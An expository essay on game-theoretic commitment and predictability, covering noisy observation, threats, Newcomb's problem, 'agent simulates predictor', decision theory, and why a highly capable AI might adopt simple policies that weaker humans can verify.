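In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions help people show their dispositions. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason not to cheat, and a blush is hard to fake. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that students who had talked for half an hour could predict one another's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma better than chance. This gives some support to the idea of translucency among people, who have a lifetime of practice at reading faces, but it is not evidence that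 they could read an artificial agent.

Valerio Capraro and Joseph Halpern proposed a different model, in which a player's intention can leak out before she acts. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will cooperate with probability *b*, and that if she decides to defect, there is a probability *t* that he will notice in time and defect as well. Cooperating gives her 3*b* on average. Defecting gives her 1 if he was going to defect anyway or if he notices, and 4 otherwise, which averages 1 + 3*b*(1 − *t*). She does at least as well by cooperating if *bt* ≥ ⅓. For example, if she is 80% sure that he will cooperate, she does at least as well by cooperating if she thinks there is at least a 42% chance that he would notice.

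An artificial agent can show others how it makes decisions in a way that people can't. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld describes a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities, and publishes the system's source code. Others can then run the code to see how it would respond to them. If two agents both publish their code, each can make its cooperation conditional on the other's code.

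### What if the others might be mistaken?

So far we have assumed that the follower sees the leader's commitment perfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games* (1995), the economist Kyle Bagwell argued that even a slight chance of the follower observing it incorrectly can eliminate the leader's advantage.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy 2016) sets out his example, which is strategically the same as Conitzer and Sandholm's table. The leader's payoffs are all 2 higher, and the follower's payoffs differ in ways that don't affect his best responses. Suppose Bob gets a report of Ann's action that is right 99% of the time, and he is certain she will choose Bottom. If the report reads "Top", he will assume it is wrong and choose Right anyway. But then Ann can choose Top and get 4 instead of 3. Her commitment fails because Bob is so sure of it that he ignores evidence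 against it. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is Top and Left, where she gets 2, the same as if she could not commit.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In the version above, Ann chooses Bottom 99% of the time and Top 1% of the time. A report of "Top" is then as likely to be true as false, so Bob no longer ignores it. After such a report, he chooses Right about 49% of the time and Left about 51%, which is just enough to stop Ann from preferring Top. The 1% chance of error lowers her average payoff by only 0.01, to 2.99.

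Turocy used a computer program to find every equilibrium and showed that this one exists as long as the reports are at least 75% accurate. Even at 75%, Ann averages 2.5. But there is also an equilibrium in which commitment achieves nothing. To work out which one the players should expect, Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how players settle on an equilibrium. The combined theory selects the one that preserves most of the leader's advantage.

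Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this question on economics students in Berlin. Leaders earned the payoffs in the table above, at 1.60 German marks per point. Each group had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The table below shows how many of the 20 leaders chose Bottom.

| Chance of a false report | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
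|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

When reports had a 10% chance of error, play in the first round was close to Bagwell's prediction, but most leaders came to choose Bottom as they gained experience. The group with perfect reports did not improve in the same way. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom, since several leaders switched to Top for no apparent reason. The groups were small and the students played for modest sums, but the results count against the claim that slight noise destroys the value of commitment in practice.

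Commitment can also lose its value when the follower must pay a small cost to observe the leader's action. If Bob is sure of what Ann will do, he won't pay to check, and if he doesn't check, she has no reason to keep her commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games such a cost leaves the players with the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't see the leader's action. The leader's advantage returns if the players are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower can pay for a more or less accurate report. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) finds that with more than two players, small noise leaves at least one of the original outcomes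 nearly intact, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs.

Commitment is less sensitive to noise in Chicken than in Bagwell's game. Ann prefers to go straight when Bob swerves, so an occasional false report doesn't tempt her to change. More generally, *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, except in games with special ties, if the leader's best commitment is a definite action, then that action and the follower's response already form a Nash equilibrium. Noise can still hurt Ann, because it brings back the equilibrium in which she swerves and Bob goes straight. If Bob is convinced that she will swerve, he may dismiss a report that she is going straight.

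### When it pays to hide

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so any information that helps one player hurts the other. In matching pennies, if Even guesses Odd's coin correctly with probability *a*, he wins 1 with probability *a* and loses 1 otherwise, so he takes an average of 2*a* − 1 from Odd per round. If he is right 75% of the time, he takes an average of 0.5 per round.

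Translucency helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma but hurts in matching pennies. Suppose Even notices what Odd intends with probability *t*, and otherwise guesses at random. He is right with probability *t* + ½(1 − *t*), so he wins *t* per round on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Ann is sure that Bob will cooperate, a one-in-three chance that he can read her intentions is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In matching pennies, the same chance would make her lose ⅓ per round on average.

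Odd's remedy, like the fugitive's at the river, is to announce the probability of each move but keep secret which move she has drawn. Announcing the probabilities doesn't gain her anything, because committing to a mixed strategy in a zero-sum game never gives a player more than the equilibrium payoff. It is also safe only if she uses the equilibrium probabilities. In Go nobody knows the equilibrium policy, and the program that beat KataGo could train against a frozen copy of KataGo until it found a weakness.

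Trading programs can also lose money by being predictable. Suppose a fund's program buys 100,000 shares in ten equal blocks, one every half hour. Someone who spots the pattern after two blocks can buy just before each of the others and sell to the fund at a higher price. If this adds one cent per share, the fund pays $800 more for the remaining 80,000 shares. Programs that carry out large orders therefore often randomize the size and timing of their trades.

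But some traders gain by announcing their orders in advance, a practice called sunshine trading that Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer analysed in 1991. People who sell to a stranger worry that he knows something they don't. If they believe that a trader who announces his order has no inside information, they may offer him a better price. He needs them to foresee that he is buying for reasons unrelated to the share's value.

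### The agent known to give in

An agent that always does what is best at the moment can be an easy target for threats. Suppose Bob can demand 10 from Ann and bind himself to retaliate if she refuses, which would cost her 50 and him 5. Once he has bound himself, she does better to pay, and if he knows that she reasons like this, he makes the demand. If he thinks she will pay with probability *p*, he expects to gain 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is more than ⅓. To deter him, she only has to convince him that *p* is less than ⅓.

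If Ann binds herself to refuse and Bob knows it, he makes no demand and she loses nothing. But suppose there is a probability *m* that he misses her commitment and makes the threat anyway. She then loses 50*m* on average by committing to refuse, compared with 10 by paying, so the commitment is worthwhile only if *m* is less than 20%. Schelling points out that she must show her obstinacy before Bob commits himself, because after that it is too late to deter him.

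Schelling collected everyday defences of this kind. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and lock. Yale instructors couldn't change a grade once it was recorded, which protected them from students' threats. A secret ballot protects voters because they can't prove how they voted, even if they want to. Other defences rely on unpredictability. If employers assign watchmen in random pairs, it is harder to know whom to threaten or bribe.

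Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational for Ann to refuse a threat when she would lose 50 by refusing and 10 by paying. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man threatened by a robber who wants him to open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and the robber sees that threats no longer have any effect. Parfit held that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, but that the later acts are still irrational. Gauthier thought that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. To decide whether to threaten Ann, Bob only needs to know whether she would pay, so he doesn't have to settle this dispute.

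### Testing a new game

To find out whether an agent would gain by being predictable in some other game, we can ask four questions.

1. If the others knew its policy and gave a best response, would it do better than in the equilibrium it expects otherwise?
2. Once they had responded, would it want to depart from the policy? If so, it needs something to bind it.
3. Can the others check the policy before they choose, and is it worth their while to do so?
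4. Would it lose if they also knew which action the policy was about to produce? If so, it should reveal only the odds.

For example, suppose a safety inspector decides each day whether to visit a firm, while the firm decides whether to follow the rules or cheat. The inspector's payoff is listed first.

| | Firm complies | Firm cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | −1, 0 | −2, −4 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |

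Without commitment, the only equilibrium is mixed. The inspector visits on a third of days, the firm cheats on a fifth of days, and the inspector loses 1.2 per day on average. If she publicly commits to visiting on slightly more than a third of days, chosen at random, the firm does best to comply every day. Her average loss falls to about 0.33, so she gains by making the frequency of her visits predictable.

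She would then be tempted to stay home, since the firm is complying anyway. She could remove the temptation by letting an outsider draw the dates and by publishing a record of past visits. The firm has good reason to check this record, because it loses 4 each time it cheats on the day of a visit. But she must keep future dates secret, because if the firm knew them, it would comply on those days and cheat on all the others, and her average loss would rise to about 4.3 per day.

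## What happens when the weaker party can predict the stronger one?

Being able to predict an opponent perfectly can leave a player worse off. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) illustrates this with a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. Ann, a human, and Bob, an agent that can fully simulate her, each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing.

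Ann doesn't know how Bob works, but she has heard that he is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, he will foresee it and write 1, since any higher number would get him nothing. So she writes 9 and Bob writes 1, which leaves him with much less than Ann despite his predictive power.

### Why the better predictor gets less

If neither player could predict the other, any two numbers that add up to 10 would be a Nash equilibrium, and we couldn't tell from the payoffs alone who would get more. Bob's forecast makes Ann the leader, even if they write their numbers at the same moment, so she can choose from the rows of this table.

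| Ann writes | Bob's best response | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | Any number | 10 if he writes 0, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Her best safe choice is 9. If she wrote 10, Bob would get nothing no matter what he wrote, so he would have no reason to write 0.

The result would be the same if Ann showed Bob her number and left the room, as one reader remarked in the discussion of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Schelling's house buyer needed a contract to make his commitment visible, but Bob can see Ann's decision without one.

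Once Bob has foreseen Ann's 9, he can't do better than write 1, which still leaves him $1 better off than before the game. He gets only $1 because Ann knows he will foresee her number and act on it. If she had thought he was guessing, she might have written 5, and he could have had $5 too.

Ann needed to know only that Bob would foresee her number and would rather have $1 than nothing. She could know both without being able to follow any of his reasoning, so the game is consistent with Vinge's principle. Another reader objected that Ann must be a perfect predictor too, since she correctly forecast Bob's 1. But she could forecast this only because she knew how accurately he predicted her. Against an opponent who often misread her, she would not have known what number to expect.

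Ann doesn't need to be certain that Bob will foresee her number and give way. Suppose he does so with probability *p* and otherwise writes 5. Ann then gets 9*p* on average by writing 9, and 5 for sure by writing 5, so writing 9 is better if *p* is more than 5/9, or about 56%.

Bob might not give way, either because he can't predict Ann or because he refuses to reward greed. If Ann knew that he would write 5 whatever he foresaw, she would write 5 too, and he would get $5 instead of $1. Soares and Fallenstein describe Bob as following updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it learned its present situation. This could lead him to always write 5, but formal algorithms for the theory often search for proofs of what each action would lead to. Such an agent proves that Ann will write 9, and then it writes 1. To do better, Bob would have to convince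 Ann, before she settles on 9, that he won't give way, and she has just as much reason to settle on it early.

One participant in the discussion gave a simpler example, in which a rock resting on the accelerator wins at Chicken against any intelligent driver. Another replied that a rock can't win anything because it doesn't care what happens. The other driver will still swerve, since his best response depends on what the rock will do, not on whether it cares. A person would find it harder to get this advantage by making herself less intelligent, because her opponent has to find out in time, as with any other commitment.

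### Newcomb's problem

Ann and Bob are competing for the same $10, but a powerful agent can also lose to a weaker predictor that wants nothing for itself. One example is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, or left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box.

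| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that the money is already in place, so taking both boxes gives the agent $1,000 more whatever the predictor predicted. Causal decision theory supports two-boxing because it holds fixed everything that the agent's action doesn't cause. The argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, the agent expects $1,000,000*p* from one-boxing and $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − *p*) from two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if *p* is more than 50.05%.

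Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for one-boxing in a different way in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). When their agent imagines choosing differently, it also imagines a change in everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure. That includes the prediction, because the predictor worked out what the procedure would choose. So the agent imagines a full box if it one-boxes and an empty one if it two-boxes.

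The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that this theory is incomplete. If an agent's procedure outputs one-boxing, it is mathematically false that it outputs two-boxing, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under the supposition that it does. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is an ordinary possibility. Soares and Fallenstein had also acknowledged that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of these suppositions. The gap matters most when the agent can find out what the predictor did, because it must then decide whether it can still suppose that the prediction would have been different.

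### When the agent can simulate its predictor

In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", which he had distilled from earlier discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma by Wei Dai and others. Slepnev published it the next year in *Example decision theory problem*. The predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions, while the agent can simulate the predictor in full. An updateless agent that would one-box in the ordinary problem now reasons its way to taking both boxes, and so doesn't get the million.

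1. Before choosing, the agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. It now treats the contents as a settled fact, so taking both boxes looks better by $1,000.
3. The predictor knows that the agent will simulate it and reason in this way. It can therefore tell that the agent will two-box, without having to simulate anything.
4. It leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

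If the predictor could see that an agent would one-box, that agent would have got $1,000,000. This agent's extra computing power has cost it $999,000. Like Ann, the predictor can't follow the stronger agent's calculations but knows how the agent will use the results.

In Slepnev's story, the agent correctly works out that the box is empty, and the predictor correctly works out that the agent will take both boxes. Some readers of the post thought that the story contradicted itself, because the agent treats the prediction as fixed even though the prediction is supposed to depend on what the agent will do. Mathematical models of the problem confirm that the agent and the predictor can both be right without contradiction.

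### More computing power or stronger axioms

In these models, the agent and the predictor each decide by looking for proofs about the other. One can be stronger by having more computing power, which lets it settle questions that would take the other too long, or by having stronger axioms, which let it prove things the other couldn't prove in any amount of time. For example, the standard axioms of set theory can prove that the standard axioms of arithmetic never lead to a false conclusion, which the axioms of arithmetic can't prove about themselves.

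*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's. It gives one side stronger axioms and the other more computing power, and the outcome depends on which side has which advantage. The computing power comes from oracles, imaginary devices that can answer questions no real computer can, such as whether any given program will ever stop.

| | "Agent trusts predictor" | "Agent simulates predictor" |
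|---|---|---|
| **Agent's advantage** | Stronger axioms | More computing power |
| **Predictor's advantage** | More computing power | Stronger axioms |
| **Agent's choice** | One box | Both boxes |
| **Agent's payoff** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In both cases, the agent looks for a proof that one of its actions would get it $1,001,000, then for a proof that one would get it $1,000,000, and so on through the smaller payoffs. It takes the action named in the first proof it finds.

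In "agent trusts predictor", the agent can't calculate what the predictor will do, but it can prove that the prediction will be correct. It finds no proof that it can get $1,001,000, because that would require the predictor to be wrong. It finds a proof that one-boxing gets it $1,000,000, so it one-boxes. The predictor has enough computing power to work this out, so it fills the box.

In "agent simulates predictor", the agent can calculate the prediction directly. If the predictor filled the box, the agent would discover this, prove that taking both boxes gets $1,001,000, and take both. If the predictor left the box empty, the agent would discover that, prove that taking both gets $1,000, find no proof of anything better, and still take both. The predictor's axioms are strong enough to prove that the agent will take both boxes whatever the prediction is, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

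So the agent does well when it knows the prediction is correct but doesn't know what it is. The same two outcomes occur in a less idealized version, where one side searches only for proofs up to a certain length.

In the losing case, it may still be reasonable for the agent to take both boxes. Its axioms can't prove that the predictor's stronger axioms are consistent, so it has no proof that the predictor is reliable. A reader of Slepnev's post called this an unfair "epistemic advantage" for the predictor. He added that giving the agent an equivalent axiom about the predictor's consistency wouldn't fix this, because both sets of axioms would then be inconsistent.

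### Is the problem unfair?

Suppose someone offers a prize only to agents who choose the alphabetically first option because it comes first. A sensible agent would usually miss the prize, but that would hardly show that it reasons badly. Two-boxers sometimes complain that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way. The usual answer is that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, not to how it decides.

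*Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* points out that this answer doesn't work for Drescher's version, because the predictor can follow an agent's reasoning only up to a certain complexity. Two agents might both one-box, one after a short argument and the other after an enormous calculation, and the predictor might fill the box only for the first. The payoff then depends on how an agent thinks as well as on what it does. Another early critic called the problem ill-posed for a similar reason. He thought a predictor should have access only to what the agent would do on each observation, not to the theory behind its choices.

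Defenders of "agent simulates predictor" have replied that it differs from the alphabet prize, which an agent can win only if it stops trying to get the most money. In "agent simulates predictor", an agent could keep that aim and still win, for example by deciding early, before it has thought so much that the predictor can't follow.

Another reply is to imagine a long series of these problems, in which the predictor learns from the agent's past choices. Only the agent's behavior would then matter, and an agent that always one-boxed would eventually find the box full. But this gives the agent a reason to one-box only if it cares enough about later rounds. It has no such reason in a round that it knows to be the last, and the predictor can foresee this. By backward induction, the agent then has no such reason in any earlier round either.

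The fairness objection has some force if the aim is to rank theories of rational choice, because any theory will do badly against a predictor designed to punish it. The objection matters much less for predicting how people and a superintelligence would deal with each other. People could respond only to what they could work out about the superintelligence. If they couldn't follow its reasoning, they might refuse to trust it even when it was going to cooperate, and it would lose the benefit whether or not that was fair.

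### People who think an AI has predicted them

In the number game, Ann benefits from knowing that Bob can predict her. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studies a case in which people lose money because they think an AI can predict them. Naito and Shirado ran four online studies with 1,305 participants in total, and registered their plans before collecting the data.

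In three of the studies, participants played a small version of Newcomb's problem for real money. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told some participants that an AI had predicted their choice, and that Box B held the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone. They told others that a random device had determined what was in Box B. Nobody was told how accurate the AI was. In the remaining study, participants read three hypothetical stories and said what they would do. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire the participant, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere, when another company offers an interview.

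| Study | Who or what decided | Share who one-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | AI | 41% |
| | Random wheel | 26% |
| 2 (601 people) | AI | 45% |
| | AI, after a chat with it | 42% |
| | Random generator, with or without trial draws | 15% |
| 3 (303 people, hypothetical stories) | AI | 27% |
| | Human expert | 37% |
| | No predictor | 11% |

Across the first two studies, the odds of one-boxing were about 3.4 times as high with the AI as with the random device. Since the contents of Box B were already fixed, everyone who one-boxed gave up $1. On average, the group would therefore earn less than if everyone had taken both boxes, by 10.7% if the AI always predicted one-boxing and by 42.9% if it always predicted two-boxing.

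The AI didn't predict anything. In Study 1, the program always gave "one box" as its prediction. In Study 2, people answered questions from a real language model, GPT-4.1, about their attitudes to risk and luck, and the chat ended with a claim that the model knew what they would do. The chat made no significant difference. A reputation for predicting people can therefore affect their choices even when the predictor has no such ability.

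It is less clear why people one-boxed. Even someone who treats her choice as evidence about the prediction should one-box here only if she thinks the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, because the prize in Box B is only three times the guaranteed dollar. In Study 2, participants in the AI groups estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and one-boxers' estimates did not differ significantly from two-boxers'. Naito and Shirado think the two groups differ in whether they see their final choice as tied to the one they expected to make. Their statistical model of this idea fits the data best, but only slightly better than a model in which everyone treats the choice as evidence.

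Some participants may have taken only Box B by mistake. A few, all of whom had passed a test of whether they understood the rules, explained that they had expected the AI to predict that they would cautiously take both boxes, so they did the opposite. But if the AI had predicted both boxes, Box B would have been empty.

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. When it predicted two-boxing, one-boxers got nothing, and fewer people one-boxed as the rounds went on. But 31% of this group still one-boxed in the fifth round, about twice the share with the random generator in Study 2 (Study 4 had no random group of its own). The AI's accuracy over both halves rose from 51% to 59% because people moved towards its predictions, which never changed.

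The larger effect of human experts in Study 3 suggests that people respond to predictors in general, not only to AI. The stakes were far smaller than in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the uncertain prize is a thousand times the sure one. The AI also had nothing to gain or lose from what participants did, so we can't infer from the studies how many people would write 9 against Bob.

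## Why would a highly capable agent adopt a simple policy?

The powerful agent in "agent simulates predictor" would have got a million dollars if it had decided to take only one box through reasoning short enough for the predictor to follow. This suggests that when a very capable agent's gains depend on being understood by a party with less computing power, it should choose a simple policy that the other party can analyse, even if a cleverer policy would do better unobserved.

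### A simple rule and a cleverer one

Suppose Ann, a human, and Bob, a superintelligence, play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both know the number of rounds. If neither can commit to a strategy in advance, backward induction leads them to defect in every round, and each gets a total payoff of 10.

Now suppose Bob can bind himself to a policy that Ann reads before the first round. He might choose tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Ann's best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when Bob can no longer retaliate. She gets 31 and he gets 27.

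Suppose Bob tries to improve on tit for tat by playing it for nine rounds and then defecting in the tenth whatever happens. If Ann mistook this for ordinary tit for tat, he would get 28. But if she reads it correctly, she has nothing to lose by defecting in the ninth round as well, because he will defect in the tenth anyway, and he gets only 25. If his policy is too complicated for her to predict, she may defect throughout, in which case he can't get more than 10.

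In the leader's problem described earlier, the leader could commit to any policy. Bob's choice is narrower, because a commitment that Ann can't understand won't influence her in the way he wants. The most he can get is

*W* = the maximum of *u*(*x*, *y*), over all pairs in which Ann can analyse *x*, and *y* is her best response to *x*.

*W* can't be more than *V*, the most Bob could get if she understood everything. The difference is what he loses by using only policies she can understand. He should accept this loss if *W* is still more than he would get by using a policy she can't understand.

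The argument has three premises.

1. Ann looks at Bob's policy before she chooses. If she doesn't, he may as well use the cleverer rule.
2. She can check that the policy is really in force, and isn't just something Bob has told her. For a superintelligence this may be the hardest condition to meet.
3. She treats Bob better when she finds a policy she likes than when she finds one she can't follow. In matching pennies she would use what she learned to beat him. If she gave complicated policies the benefit of the doubt, he would have no reason to simplify.

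Bob's policy needs to be simple only where Ann's choice depends on it. He could design power stations by methods nobody understands and still have a simple rule for responding to threats. A short rule can still be hard to analyse. "Play the move most likely to win" is a short rule for chess, but a weak player can't tell which move it will produce.

### Deciding early

A powerful agent can make itself predictable by deciding before it has thought very much. Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, sketched how this might work in the "agent simulates predictor" problem. His predictor tries to prove that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof.

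The agent could simulate the predictor, but it delays doing so. It follows a rule that if it discovers, within its first *M* steps of reasoning, that the predictor expects one-boxing, it will take both boxes. If the predictor's reasoning is sound, this rule prevents the agent from making that discovery, because the discovery would make the prediction false. The agent can still work out that the box will be full *if* it takes one box, which is all it needs to decide. Because it decides quickly, the predictor may be able to follow its reasoning and fill the box.

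Wei Dai objected that the agent could always prove what the predictor does by simulating it. Nesov replied that the agent decides before it has taken enough steps to finish such a proof. Wei Dai also asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to stay ignorant about. Nesov had no complete answer, and he listed proving that the agent and predictor both settle on one-boxing as an open problem.

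Abram Demski developed a more general method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). His agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and chooses a policy based on the rough beliefs it produces. It then runs the inductor for much longer and uses the policy to turn the improved beliefs into an action. Similarly, a person might choose a rule after a minute's thought and then spend a day working out the facts needed to apply it.

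In "agent simulates predictor", the agent chooses its policy before it can work out the prediction. It still expects the box to be full if it one-boxes, so it chooses to one-box. The predictor has time to repeat this short calculation and responds to the policy it finds. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure of one-boxing, the agent can choose to one-box slightly more than 95% of the time instead of always. At 96%, it would gain an extra $40 on average.

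Demski also considers an agent whose creator will run it only if its code shows that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists, it chooses to plant them. If it already knows that it exists, the argument doesn't work as easily.

Choosing when to stop is difficult. The agent's beliefs may be wildly wrong if it stops too early, but if it stops too late it may already know what it needed not to know. Demski offers no principle for finding the right moment, and calls the method "a dirty trick". One reader suggested letting an even earlier stage of the agent choose the moment, but that stage would have even worse beliefs.

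Choosing a policy early also doesn't guarantee that others can understand it. Demski's agent searches through programs of every kind, and he says it would be better if good policies had some structure that made them legible. The method also fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment. Based on a proof he hadn't checked in detail, Demski thinks the agent would eventually convince itself never to cross.

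### Reasoning in a weaker system

Even if Ann can follow what Bob is doing, she may not be able to trust his conclusions. Alex Mennen proposed that Bob then restrict himself to a weaker system of reasoning that she already trusts. Mennen's proposal involves three mathematical theories, which could be built up as follows.

| Theory | Axioms | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | The usual axioms of arithmetic | Bob, when he wants Ann to rely on him |
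| T2 | T3, plus the claim that T3 is sound | Ann |
| T1 | T2, plus the claim that T2 is sound | Bob, in private |

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Bob can prove in his theory, T1, that Ann's theory, T2, is sound, but Ann can't prove in T2 that T1 is sound. Because T1 includes everything in T2, she would also have to prove in T2 that T2 itself is sound, which is impossible, just as the axioms of arithmetic can't be used to prove their own soundness. So if Bob tells Ann that he has proved something in T1, she has no proof that it is true. If he proved it in T3, which she can prove is sound, she can accept it without repeating his work.

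Ann also has to know that Bob used only T3. Mennen suggests that Bob should decide to restrict himself quickly enough that Ann can simulate him making the decision. Some things Bob can prove in T1 can't be proved in T3, so the restriction prevents him from using them in his dealings with Ann.

Mennen applies this to "agent simulates predictor", where the predictor has the stronger axioms and so is the one that needs to restrict itself. He assumes the predictor wants the agent to one-box. The predictor commits itself to a weak theory that the agent trusts, simulates the agent, and predicts that the agent will act as it did in the simulation. This takes very little logic. The agent doesn't need to use all its computing power. It simulates the predictor only up to the commitment, concludes that the prediction will be correct, and one-boxes.

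Mennen's other application is an agent that repeatedly designs its own successor and wants to prove that each one reasons soundly. Each successor must use a weaker theory than its predecessor. If the theories were numbered down from 1,000, the agent would run out after a thousand successors. Mennen instead labels them with infinite ordinals, an extension of the counting numbers. Any descending sequence of ordinals still ends, but it can be extremely long, and the agent can put off deciding how long.

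The agent can also leave notes for its successors, each labelled with the theory it used to check the note. A successor that uses a stronger theory than the one on the label can accept the note without rechecking it. One reader asked how an agent would know when to restrict itself, since it might not know that any agent with a weaker theory existed. Like Nesov's agent, it needs to know which agents it is trying to be predictable to.

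### Simple strategies in repeated games

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had argued for simple policies much earlier, based on two computer tournaments in which programs submitted by different people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry in both tournaments and won both. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod attributed its success partly to its clarity. Other players could easily recognise it and see that they would do best by cooperating with it. A very complicated program could look random, and there is no point in cooperating with an opponent that doesn't seem to respond. He advised players not to be too clever, though he noted that keeping the other side guessing is useful in a zero-sum game such as chess.

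However, the tournaments didn't test clarity separately. Tit for tat also never defected first, retaliated at once and forgave at once, and any of these could have mattered more than clarity. The results also depended on who entered. A more forgiving rule, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second.

Game theorists have studied simplicity more exactly by restricting players to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton's current state determines its move, and the opponent's move then determines the automaton's next state. Tit for tat needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

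This restriction can make cooperation possible in the ten-round game. Suppose Ann plays tit for tat, and Bob wants to cooperate nine times and then defect. Ann cooperates in every round until he defects, so until then his machine's next state depends only on its current one. If the machine returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same loop and never defect. It therefore needs ten states, one for each round. With nine, it must defect by the ninth round if it defects at all, and defecting in both the ninth and tenth earns him 29. He would get 30 by cooperating throughout, so tit for tat is a best response for him, and likewise for Ann. If both players are limited to machines with between two and nine states, they can therefore cooperate in equilibrium in all ten rounds.

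Neyman (1985), in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation In The Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that cooperation is still possible with much larger machines. If each player's machine has as many states as the cube of the number of rounds, for example, a long enough game has equilibria as close as we like to full cooperation. His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, adds that once the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, constant defection is again the only equilibrium outcome.

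Cooperation between these larger machines doesn't depend on simplicity, though. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises this approach because it usually relies on a pattern of moves so complicated that the machines have no states left for anything else, and any noise would make the pattern collapse. A superintelligence would have no such limit on its states unless it imposed one on itself, for example by delegating its moves to a small machine that Ann can inspect.

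Simplifying a policy can also remove the part that makes it work. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) considered players who choose machines to play an endless game for them. They want the highest average payoff but, among machines that do equally well, prefer the one with the fewest states. If both machines play tit for tat, they never defect, so neither uses the state in which it retaliates. Each player therefore prefers to drop that state, but this leaves a machine that always cooperates, which the other player can exploit. Rubinstein proved that full cooperation is impossible under these conditions.

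*Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information* reports a similar result from a simulation. A population of automata that began by defecting often evolved to cooperate, but cooperation broke down when large automata were penalised. A penalty for frequent switching between states did not harm cooperation. If Bob simplifies his policy for Ann's benefit, he should therefore keep his response to defection, even if he expects never to use it.

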